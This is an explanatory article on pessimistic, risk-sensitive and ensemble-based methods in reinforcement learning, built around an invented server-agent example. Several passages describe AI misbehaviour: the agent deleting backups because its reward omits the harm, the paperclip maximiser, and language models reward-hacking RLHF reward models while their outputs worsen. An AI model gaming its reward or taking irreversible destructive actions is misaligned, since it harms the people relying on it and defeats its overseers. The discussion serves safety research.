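# Pessimism and Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning as Sources of Caution in AI Agents

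## What caution means for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. The standard version considers only the average reward, so a possible disaster matters only as much as it lowers that average, and an estimate based on four observations counts as much as one based on four hundred.

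Researchers have developed many variants of reinforcement learning that make agents more careful. Pessimistic methods assign lower values to actions with little evidence about their results, while risk-sensitive methods assign lower values to actions whose results vary widely. Other methods cap a cost measured separately from the reward, or plan for the worst environment consistent with the evidence. These techniques matter to AI safety because an agent that avoided drastic and untested actions would do less damage whenever its goals or beliefs were wrong. But an agent can be careful in one of these ways and reckless in another, so distinguishing them requires some terminology.

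### States, actions, rewards and values

At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. A state might be a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs, and an action might be a motor command or a choice of treatment (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). The reward is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a trained network.

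*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this set-up as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probabilities of the starting states, a reward function and a discount factor, γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

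The agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible on average. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward. Murphy notes that γ can also be read as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ.

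Discounting alone can make an agent give too little weight to slow harms. If one step is a day and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a loss a year from now counts for 0.99³⁶⁵ of its size, or about 2.6 per cent, even when the reward function records it in full.

The value of a state is the average return from that state onward under a given policy. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is more specific: it is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

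Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and E averages over the next states that might follow. An algorithm called Q-learning starts from rough guesses for all the Q-values and keeps moving each guess towards the right-hand side, using steps that an agent has actually experienced. Once the guesses are good, choosing is easy: the agent compares the Q-values of the actions open to it and takes the highest. Murphy calls this the greedy policy. Most kinds of caution change either this rule or the numbers that go into it.

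### Trying things out and learning from records

While its Q-values are still rough estimates, a greedy agent may never learn that an action it underrates is better than it seems. Agents that learn online, by acting and observing the result, therefore explore. Some take a random action a small fraction of the time. Others use an exploration bonus, which adds to the reward for an action the agent has seldom tried in that state. The bonus makes unfamiliar actions more attractive, which is the opposite of caution. This makes sense as long as a bad attempt does little harm and the agent can learn from it.

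In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions during training. Levine and colleagues contrast this with two older approaches. In classic online learning, the latest policy collects the data for its own next update. Off-policy methods also reuse older data from a growing store, but the agent keeps collecting more. In offline learning, the policy in use beforehand, called the behaviour policy, collects all the data, and the new policy is deployed only after training ends. This makes offline learning attractive in healthcare and autonomous driving, where learning by trial and error is dangerous.

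The drawback of learning offline, as Murphy explains, is that nobody knows what the untaken actions would have led to, and the agent cannot try them to find out. Steier describes the same problem as one of coverage, meaning how well the dataset covers the situations that a new policy would bring about. An online learner can improve its coverage by exploring, but an offline learner is limited to the dataset it was given. It can only protect itself against the gaps, and pessimism is a way to do that.

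### A constructed example: the server agent

The invented example below uses numbers that distinguish the different kinds of caution. An agent that maintains a company's servers has learned offline from the company's records and must now choose one of four actions.

| Action | Times in the records | Payoff | Average payoff | What else is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: restart a service | 400 | 5 every time | 5 | |
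| B: migrate to a new system | 4 | an estimate only | 9 | The company could reverse the migration |
| C: use a cheap provider | 400 | 10 with probability 0.9; −20 (an outage) with probability 0.1 | 7 | |
| D: delete old backups | 400 | 8 every time | 8 | Nobody can undo it, and the reward leaves out the harm |

The agent makes one choice and receives one payoff, so discounting doesn't matter and an action's Q-value is its average payoff. (Such problems are called multi-armed bandits, after a row of slot machines with unknown odds.) For C, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 9 − 2 = 7. A greedy agent compares 5, 9, 7 and 8, and picks B.

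The agent chooses B only because its estimated average payoff is 9. It ignores the 4 in the second column and the fact that the company could go back to its old system. B may well be the right choice, since the true average payoff of a migration could just as easily be above 9 as below it. But the agent chose B without considering how little it knows, and it would delete the backups if B were not an option.

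### Chance and ignorance

The payoffs of B and C are both uncertain, but for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the outcome itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the facts. Their example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin flip, and their example of epistemic uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who doesn't know Swahili may be exactly as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can remove only the uncertainty about the word by learning more, for example from a dictionary.

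An agent often faces both epistemic uncertainty, which learning can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and remains after learning. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes an agent that will play an arcade game its designer does not know in advance. The agent's uncertainty about how the game works is epistemic. If the game turns out to be Tetris, the shape of the next piece stays random however well the agent learns to play. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same distinction to hazards. A fixed obstacle is dangerous to a robot only until the robot knows where the obstacle is, whereas a hazard with a random outcome leaves some uncertainty even after learning.

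Provider C's outages are aleatoric. The company has seen about 40 in 400 uses, and another 4,000 uses would make the one-in-ten estimate more precise but would not make the next outage easier to predict. The uncertainty about provider B comes mainly from lack of knowledge. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses a biased coin to illustrate the difference, since more flips narrow the estimate of how often it lands heads but leave each flip as random as before.

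An average estimated from 4 records is much less reliable than one estimated from 400, as action C shows. C's payoffs have a standard deviation of 9, a measure of their typical distance from the mean, and the standard error of an estimated average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. After 400 uses, the standard error of C's average is 9/√400 = 0.45. After 4 uses it would be 9/√4 = 4.5, more than half the average itself. The chance of seeing no outage in 4 uses is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, and an agent with those 4 records would conclude that C always yields 10. B's 4 records can't rule out a similar bad outcome that hasn't yet appeared.

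The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the learner can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of objects overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object, so some errors look like pure chance. The classes separate cleanly when the learner has a second measurement. Outages at C might likewise stop looking random once someone logged the provider's maintenance schedule.

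Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the distinction matters for action because an agent can often decline, wait or find out more, and finding out more helps only against ignorance. They ascribe to Bayesians the opposing argument that an agent that must decide now needs only the overall probabilities, wherever they come from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's view seems right, and it bears directly on caution. A server agent that could run a trial migration on one machine would have a reason to do so for B, but hardly any reason to run further tests on C.

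To take its own ignorance into account when it acts, an agent also needs an estimate of how much it doesn't know, and a neural network's confidence score is a poor one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a photograph that EfficientNet, an image classifier, wrongly labelled "stone wall" with 87.63 per cent confidence.

### Five things called caution

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) define the field broadly, as learning reward-maximising policies where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints during training or use. They divide the methods into those that change the criterion the agent maximises and those that change how it explores. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead distinguishes three aims, which are robustness in the worst case, keeping within constraints, and exploring without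 breaking them, and notes that one agent may need all three. Classifying agents by what they avoid, however, helps to predict what a cautious agent would do.

An agent may avoid unfamiliar actions. In the technical sense, pessimism means responding to epistemic uncertainty by scoring an action with a low estimate of its value when there is little evidence about it. In the server example, this applies to B, which has only 4 records and happens to be an action the company could reverse.

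A risk-averse agent prefers a less variable outcome to a more variable one with the same or a somewhat higher mean, even when it knows the odds perfectly. Here, risk aversion matters for action C, because one use in ten ends in an outage. More records would not make C more attractive to a risk-averse agent, because they would not make outages rarer.

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit without changing the reward. The designer chooses a harm to measure separately, such as the number of outages, and the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected number below a set figure. The limit covers only what the designer measures, so an agent limited only on outages is still free to delete backups. The limit also applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally cause a very large number of outages.

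Planning for the worst plausible world, or maximin, starts from a set of hypotheses about how the world works. For each policy, the agent finds the hypothesis that gives the worst expected result, then chooses the policy whose worst expected result is best. This differs from risk aversion, with which it is easily confused, because the worst case is a whole world with its own probabilities rather than an unlucky draw within one. If every hypothesis in the set puts the chance of an outage at 10 per cent, C is worth 7 in all of them, so maximin also values it at 7. Maximin does lower the value of B, because 4 records are compatible both with worlds in which migrations mostly succeed and with worlds in which they mostly fail.

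The remaining kind of caution, and the one most people would think of first, is avoiding drastic actions, meaning those whose effects on the world are large or hard to undo. An action can be drastic whether or not it looks unusual to the agent. D is drastic, yet it appears in 400 records and brought a reward of 8 every time. Judging by the data alone, it is the most reliable way to get more than 5. The problem is that the reward doesn't account for the company losing its means of recovery.

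Murphy illustrates such faults with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. A user rewards an agent for making as many paperclips as possible but forgets to add constraints, such as not killing people, and an optimal agent turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. Deleting backups results from the same kind of omission on a much smaller scale. An agent can't detect the omission by looking for thin evidence or variable payoffs, because D has neither. Someone would have to supply the missing information, for example as a separate penalty for lost backups.

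### Whether caution comes unasked, and whether it lasts

In all of these cases, a designer builds in the caution. An agent that learns from reward alone has no term for caution in its objective, but ordinary training might still make it avoid drastic or unfamiliar actions. "Learned conservatism" means any such tendency in a trained policy, whatever its cause. The greedy calculation gives no reason to expect learned conservatism, since it led to the least familiar action on the list. But a trained network only approximates that calculation. If it learned from people who mostly did familiar things, it may act more conservatively than the formula, though only experiments on trained agents can show whether it does.

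The definitions give some reason to doubt that such caution, built in or not, will last as agents grow more capable and the stakes rise. Caution that comes from ignorance shrinks as the agent gathers data. After 400 migrations, B would be as familiar as a restart, and a pessimistic agent would have hardly any reason left to mark it down. Aversion to variable payoffs need not fade, because more data does not make the payoffs less variable. Reluctance to delete the backups would have to come from something other than a shortage of data, since D already has its 400 records.

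## Pessimism about actions the data do not cover

The greedy server agent chose the migration, the action with the most uncertain value estimate. Offline learners tend to make this kind of choice because picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours the noisiest ones. Pessimistic methods correct for this well, but in the server example the correction also leads the agent to delete the backups.

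### Why offline learning overrates untried actions

Suppose that ten actions are all worth exactly 0, that their payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and that the dataset holds 4 records of each action. Each action's estimated average payoff then has a standard error of 0.5 and is as likely to be too low as too high. But the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and the highest of the ten is about 0.77 on average, so the agent tends to overestimate the value of the action it picks.

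This gets worse when some actions have far fewer records than others. If nine of the actions have 100 records each and the tenth has only one, the nine estimates will mostly lie within 0.2 of zero, while the tenth could easily be 1 or −1. The greedy agent picks the tenth action about 44 per cent of the time, and when it does, it overrates the action by about 0.9 on average. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem spurious correlation. The agent chooses using the same data that produced the errors, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated.

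In tasks with many steps, the errors also spread. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation contains the agent's own estimate of the value of the best action in the next state, and learning from its own later estimates is called bootstrapping. The action that looks best may be one that nobody ever took in that state. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that the Q-values are trained only on recorded actions, but their targets use actions from the new policy, which training steers towards the actions with the highest Q-values, including those that are high by mistake. If one state's value is 4 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the value of a state that always leads to it ten steps later is still about 3.6 too high.

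An online agent would correct the mistake by trying the overrated action, which an offline agent cannot do. Kumar and colleagues report an example from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour on which random actions score about 0 and an expert about 100. Soft actor-critic, a standard online method, scored 0.7 when it learned only from recordings of an expert controlling a simulated one-legged hopper. Plain imitation of the same recordings scored 109.0.

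### Subtracting a penalty at every step

Jin and colleagues propose an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last step of a task. For each state and action it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, and then subtracts a penalty Γ:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a).

The algorithm clips the result to the range of returns that the remaining steps could produce. It then picks the highest-scoring action in each state and uses that action's lowered score to compute values for the previous step. Penalties add up along a path, so an action with thousands of records still loses value if it leads to a state where every available action has only a few records.

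The penalty must be large enough to cover the likely error. Jin and colleagues require that, with a chosen high probability, every estimate of reward plus next-state value is off by at most its penalty Γ, across all states, actions and steps. For a class of problems with a simple linear structure, they show that an exploration bonus from online learning meets this requirement when it is subtracted instead of added.

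Where an agent can count how often each action occurs in each state, the count n can set the penalty. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a version in which the penalty is proportional to 1/√n, so it shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. With a penalty of 20/√n, the server agent's scores become:

| Action | Records | Estimated average | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
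| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: restart a service | 400 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B: migrate to a new system | 4 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| C: use a cheap provider | 400 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| D: delete old backups | 400 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

B falls from first place to last, although the company could have reversed it, and the agent deletes the backups.

Changing the weight doesn't fix this. With a penalty of c/√n, B scores 9 − c/2 and D scores 8 − c/20, so D overtakes B once c exceeds about 2.2. Raising c further never puts A or C ahead of D, because all three have 400 records and lose the same amount. More data on migrations would change the choice if B's average stayed at 9. With c = 20, B would tie with D at 100 records and pass it after that.

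### What the data must cover

The guarantee behind this method is easiest to follow for a single decision. Let a* be the best action and â the one the agent picks. If no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty, then

value of â ≥ score of â ≥ score of a* ≥ value of a* − 2Γ(a*).

The score of â cannot exceed its true value, because the penalty the agent subtracted is at least as large as any overestimate. That score is also at least the score of a*, because the agent picked the action with the highest score. The score of a* is at most two penalties below its true value, one for a possible underestimate and one for the subtraction.

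The penalty on â does not appear in the result, so the agent can no longer be misled by a bad action with few records. How large the shortfall can be depends only on how well the data cover the best action. Jin and colleagues prove the same for tasks with many steps, where the shortfall is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. In the linear problems, if the data cover that path well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes.

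If D is the best action according to the reward, the server agent's loss is at most 2. If B is the best, the bound on the loss is 20, which is too loose to be useful. The method is unlikely to choose an action that turns out unexpectedly bad, but it can easily miss a good one.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, define the standard measure of coverage, in essence, as the largest ratio of how often a policy would take an action in some state to how often the dataset contains that state-action pair. The server dataset has 1,204 records, so the ratio is about 3 for a policy that always restarts a service (1,204/400) and 301 for one that always migrates (1,204/4). Steier notes that a large ratio increases the amount of data needed, however simple the problem is, and that an infinite ratio rules out reliable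 improvement without further assumptions.

Even good coverage of the best policy is not always enough. Liu and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the coverage ratio is at most 2 and the learner knows that the correct Q-function is one of only four candidates. The candidates are also closed under the Bellman equation, a property called Bellman completeness that many proofs assume. At the first step the learner must choose between two actions. Their rewards differ by a small amount Δ, and they lead to two large groups of states that the candidate functions do not distinguish. The learner needs either about 1/Δ² samples to tell the rewards apart, or roughly the square root of the number of states in samples to see the same intermediate state twice. With less data, it may know the values quite well and still be unable to tell which policy is safe to use.

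Jin and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their linear problems by assuming much more structure. In all their results, they also assume that the records come from the environment the agent will act in, so a penalty based on old records does not protect the agent if the servers have changed since.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Counting fails when states are camera images or joint angles, because almost no state occurs twice. Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, instead changes the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a given policy π, Kumar and colleagues use

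loss = ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + α · (E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]).

The squared term is the ordinary Q-learning loss, which pulls each recorded action's Q-value towards a target, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. E_π[Q(s, a)] is the average Q-value of the actions the policy would choose in the recorded states. It adds to the loss, so training pushes those values down. Training pushes up the Q-values of the recorded actions, because their average, E_data[Q(s, a)], is subtracted from the loss. The weight α sets the strength of both pushes, which cancel out for any action that the policy would choose as often as it appears in the records.

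If the agent can store a separate number for every state and action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks a in state s, and β(a|s) is the share of the records for state s in which a occurs. An action that the policy favours more than the records do loses value, and an action that it favours less gains some.

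If α = 0.01 and the policy being evaluated always migrates, B's Q-value falls to 9 − 0.01 × (301 − 1) = 6, because B makes up 4 of the 1,204 records. The policy never deletes backups, so D's Q-value rises to 8 − 0.01 × (0 − 1) = 8.01, slightly above its true average of 8. CQL therefore gives a low estimate for the policy and a high one for an action the policy doesn't take.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The correction π/β − 1, averaged over the policy's own choices, is never negative, so with a large enough α the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This guarantee does not extend to every individual action. Removing the upward push would extend it, but would make the estimates lower than necessary. The α that the proof requires shrinks as the number of records grows. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action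 occurs at least once in every recorded state, which is rarely true of a real dataset.

CQL leads the server agent to the same choice as the count-based penalty. A policy of always deleting backups gets a value of 8 − 0.01 × (3.01 − 1) = 7.98, compared with 6 for always migrating.

The practical version of CQL replaces E_π[Q(s, a)] with a soft maximum, log Σ exp Q(s, a), which puts the most downward pressure on the highest Q-values. Kumar and colleagues tested it in 2020 on D4RL's simulated walking and running robots, averaging over four training runs. The gains were largest on datasets that mixed random and expert behaviour, where CQL scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5 on the three robots and the best rival on each scored 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1. Imitation scored 10.1 or less because it copied the random behaviour along with the expert's. On data from a single half-trained policy, CQL had little or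 no advantage, scoring 44.4 against the best rival's 45.5 on one robot and 79.2 against 81.3 on another. Newer methods, most of them also pessimistic, have since outperformed it.

### When the penalty is too strong

The theory requires α to be large enough, but in practice a designer can easily set it too high. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe CQL's performance as highly sensitive to α and cite three earlier studies that found the same. If α is too high, the agent greatly underestimates the value of even those actions that the data support well, and it stays closer to the recorded behaviour than the evidence warrants.

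An ordinary target follows the record for one step and then relies on the agent's own estimate. Kim and Oh's remedy is to average targets that follow the recorded sequence for one step, two steps, three steps and so on, giving each longer target λ times the weight of the one before. The Q-values then converge to those of a mixed policy that acts as the recorded behaviour policy with probability λ and as the new policy otherwise. This mixed policy stays close to the recorded behaviour, so a small α is enough.

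Kim and Oh prove that, ignoring sampling error, the mixed policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. They report better D4RL scores than earlier one-step methods across a wide range of α, and find that an agent trained this way avoids the usual drop in performance when it starts to learn online. But the method is less sensitive to α partly because it ties its estimates to the actions of the people or programs that produced the data, so the agent depends more on how they behaved.

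### Learning without a penalty

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) question whether offline learning needs a penalty. They train 100 models of the environment on the same data and treat each as possibly correct. Their agent, NEUBAY, maximises its average return over these models, whereas a pessimistic agent would guard against the ones in which it would do badly. NEUBAY also remembers what has happened since it began to act, so it can work out during use which models fit its environment.

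An example with two slot machines illustrates the idea. The dataset covers only one of them, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty always plays the familiar machine, however good the other one is. An agent without a penalty tries the unfamiliar machine for a while and then settles on the better of the two. It loses a little if the unfamiliar machine is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

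Overestimation still has to be controlled in longer tasks, and Ni and colleagues do this with long imagined runs. The agent uses a model to predict the rewards for H steps and only then adds its own value estimate, multiplied by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, an error in that estimate keeps 99 per cent of its size after 1 step but less than 8 per cent after 256. The run stops early if the models' predictions differ more than they ever do on the dataset. When Ni and colleagues lowered this threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement on the dataset, so that runs stopped sooner, the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above the actual results. NEUBAY therefore doesn't penalize uncertainty but still measures it to decide how long to use its models' predictions.

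Its results depend on the data. Ni and colleagues compared it with other methods on 33 datasets:

| Type of dataset | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-quality behaviour | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY set a new best average on 7 of the 33, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Across whole benchmarks, however, it trailed some pessimistic methods. On D4RL's walking and running tasks, it averaged 80.1, close to the best rival's 83.6. On AntMaze, where a simulated ant must find its way through a maze, it averaged 28.8, while the best rival that also learns a model of the environment averaged 64.9.

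Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY, based on how much the models disagree, and varied its weight. On D4RL's walking and running tasks, weights of 0.04 and 0.2 made almost no difference to the average score, while a weight of 1 lowered it from 80.1 to 73.1 and a weight of 5 lowered it to 57.4. The comparison favours the version without a penalty, because the other settings had been chosen for that version. The effect also varied widely between datasets. The right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one hopper dataset and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a dataset of human demonstrations with a robot hand, but each needed a different weight.

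Finding the right weight is harder outside a benchmark. Ni and colleagues tuned their settings by running the trained agents in the true environment. They describe this as common practice and say it was also done for the rival methods. A hospital or server operator that uses offline learning because trial and error is dangerous cannot tune its settings this way.

These experiments show that a penalty is not always the best way to handle sparse data, particularly when the recorded behaviour was poor and the agent can adapt during use, but they don't justify removing it where mistakes could do serious harm. NEUBAY learns about an unfamiliar action by trying it, which is reasonable for a slot machine or a reversible migration. Ni and colleagues suggest putting the penalty back in safety-critical uses.

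### What the penalty protects against

The penalty covers the possible gap between the estimated and true reward. For D that gap is practically zero. Neither reward includes the harm from losing the backups, so the penalty cannot reflect that harm, and more records would only make the agent more confident in deleting.

Kumar and colleagues prove a guarantee for CQL that they call safe policy improvement. With high probability, the learned policy earns at most slightly less reward than the behaviour policy. "Safe" here refers only to reward, so a policy that earns more by deleting every backup satisfies the guarantee.

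Pessimism can still stop a drastic action if the people whose actions were recorded avoided it. With only 4 deletions on record, D's score would be 8 − 10 = −2, and the agent would use the cheap provider instead. This protection would come from the staff's caution. In the example, the staff deleted old backups 400 times, so a pessimistic agent that learns from their records deletes them too.

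## Penalties for a model's uncertainty and for leaving familiar behaviour

Where counting records is impossible, an agent can learn several models from the same data, each from a different random starting point, and compare their predictions. Disagreement within this set of models, called an ensemble, suggests that the data are not enough to determine the right prediction. A designer can subtract that disagreement from the reward. Developers of language models more often penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy, regardless of what the agent knows.

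### When five models disagree

Suppose the server agent has five models, which predict payoffs of 14, 12, 9, 7 and 3 for action B, the migration. Their mean is 9 and their standard deviation is about 3.8. With a penalty weight of λ, B scores 9 − 3.8λ. At λ = 1 that is about 5.2, just above the certain payoff of 5 from action A, restarting a service. At λ = 2 it is about 1.3, so the agent prefers A. The preference switches at about λ = 1.04, and the designer can't determine from the records whether λ should be above or below that value.

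All five models predict a reward of 8 for deleting the backups (D), because all 400 deletions gave a reward of 8. D's score therefore stays at 8 for any λ, and is higher than B's once λ exceeds about 0.26.

### Penalties inside a learned simulator

Model-based methods use the dataset to learn a simulator, which predicts the next state and reward, and then train the policy on simulated experience. The policy tends to find the places where the simulator is wrong in its favour. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, respond by lowering the simulated reward:

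penalised reward = predicted reward − λ · u(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the simulator's error for action a in state s. If u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost reward, a policy's penalised return in the simulator cannot exceed its real return. The agent then maximises a floor under its real performance. Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much as any other policy, less 2λ times the total error estimate along that other policy's simulated path.

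Nobody has an error estimate that meets this condition in practice. Each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and MOPO uses the largest standard deviation as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee. It also differs from disagreement between the networks, although the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as ensemble disagreement. For the cheap provider (C), every network could correctly predict a standard deviation of 9, so the original MOPO would penalise C for chance variation, however many records the agent had. It might penalise B very little if the four recorded migrations had similar results. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that later researchers tried other ensemble-based estimates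 in MOPO.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) do use disagreement, and they replace the gradual penalty with a fixed one that applies above a threshold. They train four models and measure the largest gap between any two predictions of the next state. If the gap exceeds the threshold, the simulator sends the agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to −100κ. If the same rule were applied to payoffs, the gap for B would be 14 − 3 = 11, and any threshold below 11 would turn the migration into a permanent breakdown. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the gradual penalty because it lets an agent take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

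On twelve of D4RL's walking and running datasets, Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL, against 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. MOPO did better on tasks that required the agent to leave the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and rewarded their agent for jumping as well. The best recorded run earned 1,809 under the new reward, and MOPO earned 4,017. MOPO without its penalty earned 2,971, and the best rival that learned no simulator earned 1,070. An uncertainty penalty therefore doesn't have to confine an agent to what it has seen. If the simulator's error estimate stays low, the penalty doesn't stop the agent from doing something new, even something drastic. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) extends MOPO's approach to real robots.

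### Several reward models for one language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. As training continues, the score often keeps rising after the responses have started to get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. An obvious defence is to use an ensemble of reward models.

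Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label the data for five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus λ times the variance. For the five predictions about B, these rules give 9, 3 and 1.6 respectively, using the λ of 0.5 that worked best in their tests.

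When the language model generated up to 12,500 responses and returned the one with the highest score, all three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with flipped ones. Of the three, only the plain mean still led to overoptimisation with flipped labels. In full reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for leaving the original policy, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without notably reducing quality. Without an ensemble, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2 and reduced quality considerably.

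Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with real human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On a summarisation task, they used these to pick the best of many candidate summaries and measured how often the pick beat the original model's output. It won 85.3 per cent of the time on average with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90 per cent with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Averaging the models' scores usually worked about as well as penalising disagreement between the models, so most of the gain came from having varied models.

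Even the most varied ensembles missed some faults. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent in the preference data. On another task, summaries doubled in length. All five reward models gave higher scores to these features, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

More recently, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used evaluators with less in common. It set the reward to the average judgement of four models from different developers, including the model being trained. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first but fell with longer training, while the reward kept rising.

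### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Suppose all four recorded migrations involved small databases and went well, but migrating a large one would fail. Five models trained on those records might all predict 9 for the large database. Their standard deviation would be 0, so no penalty weight would lower the score. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between models, so it misses the part they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about panels of AI judges.

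Adding more models helps only a little when their errors are correlated. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five models has an error variance of 0.6, and the average of a thousand has about 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate at which ensembles of reward models improve when the models are independent draws, such as separate training runs. But separate runs on the same misleading data converge on the same wrong answer.

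Ensembles detect some kinds of ignorance well. In the problem with two slot machines, Ni and colleagues found that their models disagreed about ten times as much over the unseen machine as over the familiar one. Ensembles are less reliable when training exploits weaknesses in the uncertainty measure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which subtracts an uncertainty penalty when choosing among candidate responses, states that the penalty must be small on typical responses and large on atypical ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles do not meet the second requirement. They cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well on borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimisation can push a language model.

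### Charging for departure from a reference policy

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that always migrates, when the reference does so 1 per cent of the time, has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. The RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a KL penalty as the most popular way to prevent overoptimisation, present in most RLHF systems as of 2026. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, adds that different practices apply when the reward comes from checkable answers.

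The agent maximises its expected reward minus β · KL(π‖π₀). To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(a) and substituting it into the objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches 0 only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses this result to interpret the reference as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

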